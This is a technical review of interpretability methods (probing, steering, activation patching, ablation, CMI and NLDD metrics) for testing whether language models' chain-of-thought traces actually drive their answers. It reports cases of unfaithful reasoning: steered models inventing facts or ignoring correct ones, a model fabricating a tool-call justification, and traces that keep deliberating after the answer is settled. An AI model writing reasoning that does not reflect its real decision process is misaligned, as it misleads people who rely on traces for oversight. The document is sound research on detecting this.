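The more direct test is to change the early answer and see whether the final one changes. Cox and colleagues ran this test on five models, including Gemma 2 9B, after measuring how much each model's answers depended on its trace. Gemma's results differ considerably between tasks. The table's last two columns give the share of answers that changed when the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis or with a misleading trace.

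| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe AUC before trace | Changed by ellipsis | Changed by misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social judgements | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

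The probe was weakest on logical deduction, where the trace improved accuracy most. On the sports questions, the final answer was highly predictable before the trace, yet removing the trace changed about half of the answers, so a high AUC alone does not show that the answer was already settled.

To steer the model, the researchers took questions it had answered correctly and added a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream at every token after the prompt, pushing towards the wrong answer:

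$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

For comparison, they also steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than random steering for every model and task, with the clearest gap in the largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Random steering also changed many answers, often close to the 50% expected from a model that is only guessing.

Steered models often invented facts to fit the new answer. In one trace, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reasoned from that to the wrong conclusion. In other traces, the model stated the facts correctly and then ignored them. For example, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. The steering could have acted through the trace when the model invented facts, but when the model ignored correct facts, the answer changed without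 support from the written reasoning.

Cox and colleagues argue that the steering can't simply have broken the model, because inventing suitable facts takes intact reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered traces had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like damage. Their judge model classified another 47 as false but coherent and 40 as true but inconclusive. However, the sample includes smaller models and very strong steering.

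The steering strength is also a problem. Since $w$ is the whole gap between the average "yes" and "no" vectors, $\alpha = -1$ would move a typical "yes" vector to the "no" average. The Messi example used $\alpha = 8$, and the sweeps went up to 20. Some answers did change at $\alpha = 2$, but a large effect at 8 shows only that later layers respond to an unnaturally strong signal. The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have influenced the answer token directly without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final phrase.

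Results for reasoning models conflict. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues could predict the answer to the anachronism questions with an AUC above 0.9, but steering did no better than random pushes. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text of the trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on whether to call an external tool. At the strongest settings, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer GPT-OSS 20B because it routes each token through only some of its parts, and they think it needs a different technique. The failure to steer that model may therefore be due more to the method than to how reasoning models work.

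Their traces also changed to fit the steering. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it couldn't. When steered towards calling a tool, it generated the justification that the user wanted the volume set to 100.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Even without steering, a model may keep deliberating in its trace after its answer is stable. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer, cut the trace off to make the model answer there, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated a choice.

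On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, well before the text monitor found a choice. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe gained accuracy than the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the two improved at almost the same rate. The contrast between the datasets was smaller for GPT-OSS (0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond).

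Part of the gap on MMLU comes from the monitor's instructions to treat a review of the options as neutral and not to guess too early. A trace that discusses four options before naming one will seem to conceal the answer even if nothing in it is false. The forced answers are better evidence that the model did not need the rest of the trace to answer.

Their probes also support the caution about the U-shaped curve. A linear probe on single tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers with 31.9% accuracy, barely above chance. An attention probe, which learns to combine vectors from all the tokens so far, reached 88.0%. With random labels it reached only 28.2%, so it was evidently decoding the answer from the activations rather than solving the questions itself. An answer can therefore be decodable from the trace as a whole but not from most individual tokens.

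### Early answers that the trace changes

An early answer may be only a first guess. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's prediction was at first the answer for Python 2, with confidence that rose to 90%. At step 38, the model mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the written reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. A researcher who had probed only at the start would have traced the circuit for an answer the model later dropped.

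Gemma's answers on anachronisms were almost perfectly predictable before the trace was written and stayed the same when the trace was removed, but a misleading trace overturned 70% of them. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning the model keeps them unless the trace contains a reason to change them. On other problems, little is settled early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), accuracy was 0.14 when the model had to answer after the second step and 0.27 after the third, and it reached 0.56 only after the whole chain.

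In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) introduced Concept Walk, a method for following such changes along a trace. They gave Qwen 3-4B safe and unsafe requests for music playlists and subtracted the average activation for safe requests from the average for unsafe ones to get a "safety direction". For each step of a trace, they averaged the activations over its tokens and measured how closely the result aligned with that direction. They then inserted a flawed step near the middle and let the model continue. They called a case "hard" if the final decision changed and "easy" if it didn't.

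In hard cases the alignment shifted for many steps, while in easy cases it soon returned to its original course. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the trace contributes to the decision in hard cases and contributes little in easy ones. But they had sorted the cases by whether the decision changed, and a continuation that argues for a different decision would produce different activations anyway. The model may also have corrected the flawed step in easy cases, as it may have done with Lanham and colleagues' planted mistakes. The method is more useful for finding the steps where a disturbance fades or takes hold.

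In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) locate the change more precisely for problems with a definite answer. They cut traces after every sentence, made the model answer, and looked for the largest jump in confidence. In GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, this jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The answer rarely changed after the jump, though in many traces the model had earlier made confident guesses that it then abandoned. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace in Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% in GPT-OSS 20B. These figures cover only problems where the trace made a clear difference, so they don't show how often models settle on an answer before writing anything.

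To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers on one side of it. The answer stayed the same in 27% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 72% when they came after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they removed the rest of the trace in the first condition, which left the model no later steps in which to recover. Altering the later numbers also changed 28% of answers, so the model still uses that part of the trace. The sentence at the boundary is still a good place to start intervening, since the answer becomes available there within a few dozen tokens.

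## Activation patching on a reasoning trace, step by step

Probes and truncated traces can suggest when a model settles on its answer, but not which activations produce it. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic procedure as three runs:

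1. Run the model on a clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which differs in the information under study, and record the scores of the candidate answers.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, replace one activation with the saved one, and record the scores again.

In one example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If the patch moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. With a reasoning trace, the input may be hundreds of tokens long, and the researcher must also decide what to do with the words of the trace.

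### Writing and aligning the pair

Patching only finds components that behave differently on the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the components that represent its language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark.

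In the pair of prompts suggested earlier for a hinted question, a professor endorses option B in one prompt and option C in the other. Patching between them can identify the components that carry the professor's choice, but it will miss any that respond to the mere presence of a professor. Finding those requires a second pair, in which one prompt contains the endorsement and the other has a neutral sentence of the same length in its place.

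Patching results can depend heavily on which words are changed. Zhang and Nanda returned to the names task, where GPT-2 small has to answer "Mary" and not the repeated "John". When they changed only the second "John", they found one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first mentions of both names, they found all three with almost every method they tried.

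Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the words instead, because noise can also disrupt the mechanism under study. On clean sentences, the name-copying heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a word replacement, they attended to the other name in the same way, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct the name-copying heads brought back the whole logit difference after a word replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

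The tokens of the two inputs must also line up, so that each position plays the same role in both. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which patches models as they recover from garbled prompts, excludes pairs whose versions differ in length. For traces, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses generated pairs of equal-length logic puzzles. A fact or rule is changed in one puzzle so that the model should choose a different premise or rule at the same position in its trace.

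### Deciding what happens to the trace text

If the model writes freely in both runs, one trace may be 180 tokens long and the other 220. The vectors at position 150 then belong to unrelated steps, so the researcher learns very little from swapping them.

One fix is to feed the model an identical trace after both prompts. Any difference between the runs must then come from the prompt, so patching at the trace positions shows whether the vectors there carry prompt information that the words don't mention. But forcing the same text removes any influence the prompt has through changing the words, so a hint that acted entirely by changing which facts the trace mentions would appear to have no effect.

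Standardised traces keep that influence. Nguyen and colleagues prompt the model with worked examples in a fixed template, where each step lists the known facts, selects a premise and applies a rule. They then teacher-force each run on its own trace, so the words can differ while the positions still match. This design is good for locating individual decisions, but a model may fill in a template differently from how it reasons in its own words.

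A third option is to patch many source positions into one target. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, compare a run that reasons before answering with a run that answers immediately. Both runs introduce the answer with the phrase "The answer is". They take a head's output at each position of the reasoning trace in turn and insert it at the position after that phrase in the direct run. They don't need to align the traces, because only the target position needs a counterpart. However, this puts a head output from the middle of a trace at a position where the model might never have produced it. A successful patch shows that the activation can push the model towards the answer from that position, but not that the model normally moves it there. The same objection applies to the hidden states that Mehrafarin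 and colleagues inserted into their answer-only runs.

This procedure does not account for later tokens that the patch would have changed. Suppose a researcher replaces the vector at "604" with one from a run where the text had 704. If the model generates the rest of the trace itself, it might continue with 744 and finish with 747. If the researcher forces the original text instead, the later steps still contain 644 and 647, and the model can copy its answer from them. The patch then seems to have no effect, although it would have changed the answer if the model had written those steps itself.

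To measure the total effect, the researcher has to apply the patch, let the model write the rest, and sample several continuations, since a single one could differ by chance. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do this with text instead of activations in *Thought Branches*. In their experiment, described earlier, they copied the opening sentences of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations at every cut. They also found that models often restate an idea after it is removed, so they count how many times they must resample before it stops reappearing.

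Sampling a hundred continuations for every layer and position would take far too much compute. A reasonable compromise is to search with forced text, then repeat the most interesting patches with free continuations. The difference between the two results gives a rough estimate of how much of a patch's effect passes through the later words.

### Choosing what to replace

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream at one layer and position first, then single heads and MLP layers, and finally the connections between them (path patching). A residual stream patch replaces everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so it is the most likely to show an effect but the least informative about what caused it.

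Even this patch may do little in a trace, because the same information often sits at several positions. If "647" occurs three times and we replace the vector at one occurrence, later heads can still read the other two. We can instead patch a whole step, or every position in the trace, at once. If that works where patching single tokens failed, the information is probably duplicated or spread out.

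Zhang and Nanda compared patching several adjacent MLP layers together with summing the effects of patching each one alone. In GPT-2 XL, the joint patch gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high, depending on how many layers it covered. The layers may interact, or the joint patch may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In both cases, the effect comes from patching the whole group and can't be attributed to its middle layer alone.

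The number of patches grows quickly. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for each trace position in a model with only half a billion parameters, so a 200-token trace would take more than an hour and a half. Attribution patching is a much faster approximation. It uses the gradient of the output measure $m$ with respect to an activation $a$ in the corrupted run to estimate what a patch would do:

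$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component at every position. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the patched activation, which is often roughly true for the output of one head but much less so for a whole residual stream. It can also miss a head that gives nearly all its attention to one position. A small change in input barely shifts that attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might redirect it. Researchers can use the approximation to choose which components to patch fully. They should also patch a random sample of the rest to check for components it missed.

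### Choosing the direction

Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to keep that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using a small example in which components A and B both feed C, which produces the output.

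| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | No recovery, because B is still corrupted | Full recovery |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | The behaviour breaks | No change, because B is still clean |

The right-hand column is what one would expect for an easy sum, where either of two routes is enough to produce the answer. Suppose A copies 647 from the last step of the trace and B adds 204 and 443 directly from the question. Noising A changes nothing, and denoising A restores the answer. Either result alone could mislead a researcher, the first into calling the trace disconnected and the second into saying that the model depends on it. To show that either route is enough, the researcher has to noise A and B separately and then together, and find that the answer changes only when both are corrupted. Backup heads can produce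 the same pattern.

The left-hand column could describe a model that follows a hint only if its trace also supports the hinted option. Denoising one head at a time would identify neither A nor B.

Denoising can also restore an answer without patching the earlier components that helped produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean output already contains the head's contribution. For the same reason, patching the late-layer residual stream at the answer position will nearly always restore the answer, whether or not that answer came from the trace, so this patch locates only the end of the circuit.

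When a professor endorses B in one prompt and C in the other, neither run is inherently the corrupted one, so whether a patch counts as denoising or noising depends on how the runs are labeled. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies another case of this kind, in which Qwen3-4B chooses between short-term and long-term options. It patches in both directions and keeps the results separate, because the model may not represent the two options symmetrically.

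### Choosing the metric

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score of the clean run's answer minus the score of the corrupted run's answer. To compare examples, researchers express the patched value as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the professor endorses B in the clean run and C in the corrupted run, and the score for B minus the score for C is 3.0 and −1.0 respectively. Patching one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1.8. Then

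$$R = \frac{1.8 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.8}{4.0} = 0.70$$

Patching the head recovers 70% of the gap. Another head might also recover 70% by itself, so this figure is not the head's share of the answer. A value below 0 means the patch widened the gap.

Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula for noising, where a low value indicates importance. If corrupting the head in the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.2, $R$ is 0.30, meaning the run has lost 70% of the gap. They discard pairs whose gap is below 0.5 because dividing by a small gap can inflate the score. With a gap of 0.1, a random shift of 0.2 would count as a recovery of 2. The filter is sensible, but researchers should report how many pairs it removes, because the results no longer cover cases where the corruption barely affected the model.

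A patch's score can change when it is computed from probabilities instead of logit differences. If B and C were the only options, logit differences of −1.0, 1.8 and 3.0 would correspond to probabilities for B of 0.27, 0.86 and 0.95, and the patch would score 0.86 instead of 0.70. The same shift in logits can barely change a probability near 0 or 1 but change it a lot near 0.5, so a component's apparent importance depends on the probability the other components already produce.

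Using probability as the metric can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests on the names task, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Measuring probability revealed only one of the two heads that make the right name less likely, while measuring logit difference revealed both.

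Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, but in denoising, a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery because damage tends to even out the scores. In the example above, equal scores for B and C would give a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.25, even if the patch carried no information about the professor's choice. Looking at the two scores separately usually reveals the problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run, can also help, though changes unrelated to the question affect it too. Accuracy is a poor guide for exploration because changes too small to flip the answer don't affect it.

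Answers of several tokens need another decision. If a model splits numbers into digits, 647 and 657 begin with the same token, and comparing scores at that token shows nothing. Dura and colleagues score only the first token of the answer and list this among their study's limitations. The researcher could instead supply the shared "6" and compare the scores of "4" and "5", or add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate:

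$$\log P(\text{647}) - \log P(\text{657})$$

A researcher can instead let the model write its answer and mark it right or wrong, as Mehrafarin and colleagues do, but the result then depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to write. With fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter of the trace rescued the most problems, though only after a search over at least 50 locations. With a higher limit, a single location in the first quarter rescued 71% to 80% of problems, compared with at most 24% for the best location in any later quarter. The token limit can therefore change whether early or late states appear to matter most.

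### Zeros, averages and resampled activations

Researchers can use ablation when they have no matched input, or when they want to know what happens if a component contributes nothing useful. Ablation replaces the component's activation with an uninformative one, and there are three common choices for the replacement.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, reserves it for when there is no contrasting pair. Zero has no special meaning in the network, and later layers may have relied on the component's usual output, including parts that are the same for every prompt, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Nguyen and colleagues set the outputs of their reasoning heads to zero and acknowledge that this problem may explain some of the resulting loss, including the loss on general-knowledge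 questions.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs. At the position of "604", an average over the same step in other sums would keep the information that a subtotal belongs there but remove its value. This is less disruptive than setting the activation to zero, but the average activation over a hundred different subtotals may still be a vector the network never produces.

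Resampled ablation replaces the activation with one from another input chosen at random, which is noising with a random partner. The model actually produced the replacement vector, and the resulting errors can be informative. If the replacement step comes from a sum with the subtotal 731 and the final answer shifts to match, the model evidently used the subtotal. With a mean or a zero, the answer just gets worse. Any one random partner may be unrepresentative, so the researcher has to average over several. For a reasoning trace, resampling seems clearly the best of the three, provided the other trace has a comparable step at the same position.

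### Four runs for a hinted question

A hint can change both the prompt and the trace, so comparing an ordinary hinted run with an ordinary unhinted one mixes the effects of the two changes. Zaman and Srivastava separate these effects by combining prompts and traces from different runs. They calculate direct and indirect effects from three of the four possible combinations, leaving out the ordinary hinted run. They compare only the final probabilities, but a researcher can also patch activations between any two of the four runs. In the table, a "hinted trace" is one the model wrote when it had the hint, whether or not the trace mentions the hint.

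| Runs | What differs | What patching isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt or hinted prompt, both with the plain trace | The prompt | Components that carry the hint without help from the trace's words |
| Plain prompt or hinted prompt, both with the hinted trace | The prompt | What the hint still adds when the trace already reflects it |
| Plain trace or hinted trace, both after the plain prompt | The trace | Components that read the trace when there is no hint to read |
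| Plain trace or hinted trace, both after the hinted prompt | The trace | Components that read the trace when the hint is also available |
| Plain prompt with plain trace, or hinted prompt with hinted trace | Both | Everything the hint changes, with the routes mixed |
| Hinted prompt with plain trace, or plain prompt with hinted trace | Both, in opposite directions | Prompt-reading and trace-reading components, which push the answer in opposite directions |

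When only the prompt differs, the trace text is identical in both runs, so the researcher can patch at any position in the trace. If patching there has an effect, the vectors at those positions carry information about the hint even though the words are the same. If patching the trace positions has no effect but patching certain heads at the answer position does, those heads probably get the hint directly from the prompt. When the traces differ, their lengths usually differ too, so it is safest to patch only at the answer position, after a closing phrase that both runs share. As before, the "plain" prompt must endorse the model's original choice so that the prompt positions stay aligned.

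Recoveries from different pairs aren't directly comparable. In the earlier invented example of mediation, adding the hint to the prompt moved the log-odds of the hinted answer by 0.77, and swapping in the hinted trace moved them by 2.23. A head that accounts for a shift of 0.4 would have a recovery of 0.52 in the prompt pair and 0.18 in the trace pair, so it makes sense to report the raw shift as well.

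The two mixed runs are also artificial, since each pairs a prompt with a trace the model didn't write in response to it. A head that matters only in those runs may be responding to the mismatch.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, show how informative it can be to change one thing at a time. They trained a three-layer transformer that reasons in six vectors, with no written words, so there is no text to hold fixed. From three inputs it has to compute

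$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1$$

in arithmetic modulo 50, and give $s_3$ as the answer. When they corrupted only $x_2$, a clean vector at the position just before the reasoning vectors restored every answer, and one at the first reasoning vector restored about 80%. When they corrupted only $x_3$, patching the reasoning vectors restored none, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored all of them. So $x_2$ acts through the reasoning and $x_3$ goes around it. Had they corrupted both inputs at once, patching the reasoning vectors would have left $x_3$ wrong, and the reasoning might have looked irrelevant.

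### Averaging and running controls

Researchers normally average the recovery over many pairs, which reduces noise but can hide differences between them. If half of the problems depend entirely on the trace and the other half bypass it, the average recovery is 0.5, the same as if every problem depended half on the trace. Plotting the individual scores reveals the difference. Researchers should also average the problems where the trace seems connected to the answer separately from those where it doesn't, because pooling them would hide the contrast the study is looking for.

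Testing many components produces false positives. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* counts an effect only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Applying that rule separately to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would flag about 51 heads even if none had any effect. Nguyen and colleagues handle this better by using one set of puzzles to choose heads and a different set to measure their joint effect.

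Controls help show whether an effect depends on what the patch contains. Random vectors of the same size, such as those Mehrafarin and colleagues used, test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Dura and colleagues also insert activations from the trace of a different question. If these work as well as the original activations, the original activations probably carry a general tendency to reason or to produce a number rather than the solution to the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise recommends patching unrelated states and repeating the experiment on new kinds of prompt.

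Activation patching also needs a control for where the patch is applied. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues replace the vectors at all the trace positions with vectors from a run without a trace, do the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere, and subtract one effect from the other. This is better than no control, but the random positions may fall on the question. If the model needs both the question and the trace, damage to the question could cancel out a real effect of the trace. A run without a trace has no vectors at the trace positions, so the researcher has to choose which vectors from that run to insert, and the choice might affect the result.

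## Finding the layers and steps at which the answer depends on the trace

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one at every position of a 200-token trace would take 204,800 patches for one pair of runs. The researcher starts with a coarser search, replacing the residual stream at all trace positions together, one layer at a time, which takes 32 patches. At the layers where this changes the answer, the researcher repeats the replacement one step of the trace at a time, then looks for heads only around the layers and steps that mattered.

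Suppose the model copies 647 from the last step of its trace, using heads in layer 18. Replacing the trace vectors at layer 10 changes the answer because the heads in layer 18 then read the replacements, but replacing them at layer 25 has no effect because the answer position already holds a copy. The layer where the effect disappears therefore roughly locates the heads that read the trace. If the model ignores the trace, replacing its vectors has no effect at any layer.

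### Scoring each layer

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues summarise this profile with the CoT Mediation Index. At each layer $\ell$, they measure how much the log-probability of a reference answer $y$ falls when they patch the trace positions:

$$\Delta_{\text{trace}} = \max\big(0,\ \log P(y) - \log P(y \mid \text{trace patched})\big)$$

$\Delta_{\text{control}}$ is the same fall for an equal number of random other positions, averaged over several draws. Then

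$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

The subtraction is meant to remove the damage that patching would do anywhere in the text, and the division keeps the index between 0 and 1. With falls of 0.9 and 0.3, the index is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. To avoid dividing noise by noise, the index is set to 0 if the two falls add up to less than 0.0001, and the divisor is never less than 0.001.

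Those floors are very low. A fall of 0.9 cuts the answer's probability to 41% of its original value, while a fall of 0.009 cuts it only to 99%. Yet falls of 0.009 and 0.003 also give an index of 0.5. The index can also be 0 when the effect is large, as with falls of 0.9 and 1.0. Reports should include both falls alongside the index.

The main results come from the first 20 questions of StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues count a layer as active if its index is above zero.

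| Model | Mean index | Active layers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
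| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, and both list 32 layers with activity in layers 29 to 31. Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so its row is almost certainly a copy of the one for phi-2. This matters because Sathyanarayanan and colleagues contrast Qwen3-0.6B with DialoGPT-large, saying that the first follows the trace in late layers and the second in early layers.

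Some of the other rows reflect very few cases. For Qwen3-8B, 0.14% of 36 layers over 20 prompts is one layer in one prompt. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are both reasoning models and have the lowest scores, which counts against Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning training explains why Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores higher than the much larger phi-4.

### What a score of zero means

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a score near zero may mean only that the information had already left the trace positions. That could explain low scores in late layers, but not Qwen3-4B's score of zero at all 36 layers, because the information has had little chance to move in the first few layers.

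There are other possible explanations. Qwen3-4B may not need the trace for these questions, or the control patches may have done as much damage as the trace patches. Patching the trace may also have made the answer more likely, which the index records as zero. This is plausible given the prompts. The version without a trace is the question followed by "Final answer:" and the reference answer, and the patch takes vectors from the same token positions in that shorter text. The short prompt's answer line is at the positions where the trace begins in the long prompt, so the patch may insert the answer itself.

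The model also did not write the "trace". For StrategyQA, the trace consists of facts and other supporting material from the dataset, plus the cue "Let's think step by step." A low score therefore suggests that the model can do without supplied background facts, but it is weak evidence of whether the model uses its own reasoning. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the trace is the cue alone. It contains no reasoning for the model to bypass, although Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report a "near-total bypass regime" there.

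Their arithmetic test is more informative because its prompts include worked solutions. On 20 GSM8K problems (school arithmetic), DialoGPT-large's index ranged from 0 for five problems to 0.87 for one. They suggest that the index rises with the amount of computation a problem needs. If difficulty is measured by the model's confidence, the pattern is loose at best, since the problem with the second-least likely answer scored 0.

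### Scoring each step

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, test which steps of a trace the answer depends on. They corrupt one step of a correct trace, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", delete every step after it, and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. Because this method changes only the text, it can locate a step but not a layer.

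They define the model's preference as the highest logit for the right answer minus the highest logit for anything else, divided by a constant $S$:

$$LD = \frac{\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{best other}}}{S}$$

$S$ is the average standard deviation of the model's logits on clean traces. The score, called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

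$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it falls to −2, so that a wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one, NLDD is 150. If it rises to 6, NLDD is −50.

$S$ has no effect on the score, because it is the same in all three places in the formula and cancels. Ye and colleagues present it as what makes different models comparable, but any comparability comes from dividing by the clean margin. That division inflates the score when the margin is small, just as a small gap does in the recovery formula for patching.

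They tested three models on 100 examples per task. The tasks included Dyck-n, in which the model has to name the next closing bracket, and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures.

| Model | Brackets: accuracy / NLDD | PrOntoQA: accuracy / NLDD | GSM8K: accuracy / NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% / 3.0 | 100% / 20.6 | 100% / 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 47.2% / 9.5 | 100% / 84.3 | 100% / 96.1 |
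| Gemma-2-9B | 0% / 12.5 | 99% / −52.5 | 100% / 61.5 |

The accuracies are high partly because the examples were chosen from those the models answered correctly. Gemma's score on brackets is therefore puzzling, since a model with no correct answers should have had no examples left.

Gemma's score of −52.5 on PrOntoQA means that corrupting the trace strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. A trace with no influence would score about 0, so this large effect in an unexpected direction doesn't justify Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the trace is a rationalization written after the fact. The corruption itself could be responsible. It can turn "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a denial may push a model towards "False", which is sometimes the right answer. Scoring puzzles with true and false answers separately would test this.

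On the bracket task, a probe could predict the stack depth (how many brackets are still open) from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, though the model solved none of the problems. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma has the necessary information but fails to use it. However, each step of the trace states the depth in words, as in "stack depth is 2", and the probe uses the hidden state at the end of the step, so it may only be recovering the number from the text. Depth is also not enough to solve the task, which requires tracking which kind of bracket is open.

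### Does influence fade after 70–85% of the chain?

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. They place it at 70–85% of the chain and suggest that the steps after it could in theory be cut.

The paper's table shows a wider spread than the claimed range. The most influential step is 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, 9 or 11 of 12 on brackets, and 11 or 16 of 16 on PrOntoQA. These positions are between 63% and 100% of the way through the chain, and only three of the nine values are in the claimed range. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the most influential step is the last one, so there are no later steps to cut.

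The peak is hard to interpret because the researchers delete everything after the corrupted step, so that step is always the last one the model reads. In the sum 204 + 443, changing the final step to "644 + 3 = 657" leaves two correct subtotals and a wrong total that the model can copy. Changing the first step to "204 + 400 = 704" leaves the model with one wrong subtotal and the rest of the sum to do. The score for the first step therefore reflects the loss of two later steps as well as the error, while the score for the final step reflects only the error. Ye and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that a low score may mean the earlier steps were already enough.

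For Gemma on PrOntoQA, the steps beyond the horizon are supposed to matter little, but they seem to have had the larger effect. The score was −22.9 at the horizon and fell to −120.2 beyond it, so the highest score was the one closest to zero.

A better design would use three versions of each trace: the full one, one cut after a correct step $k$, and one cut after a corrupted step $k$. Comparing the first two shows whether the answer depends on the later steps, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the error.

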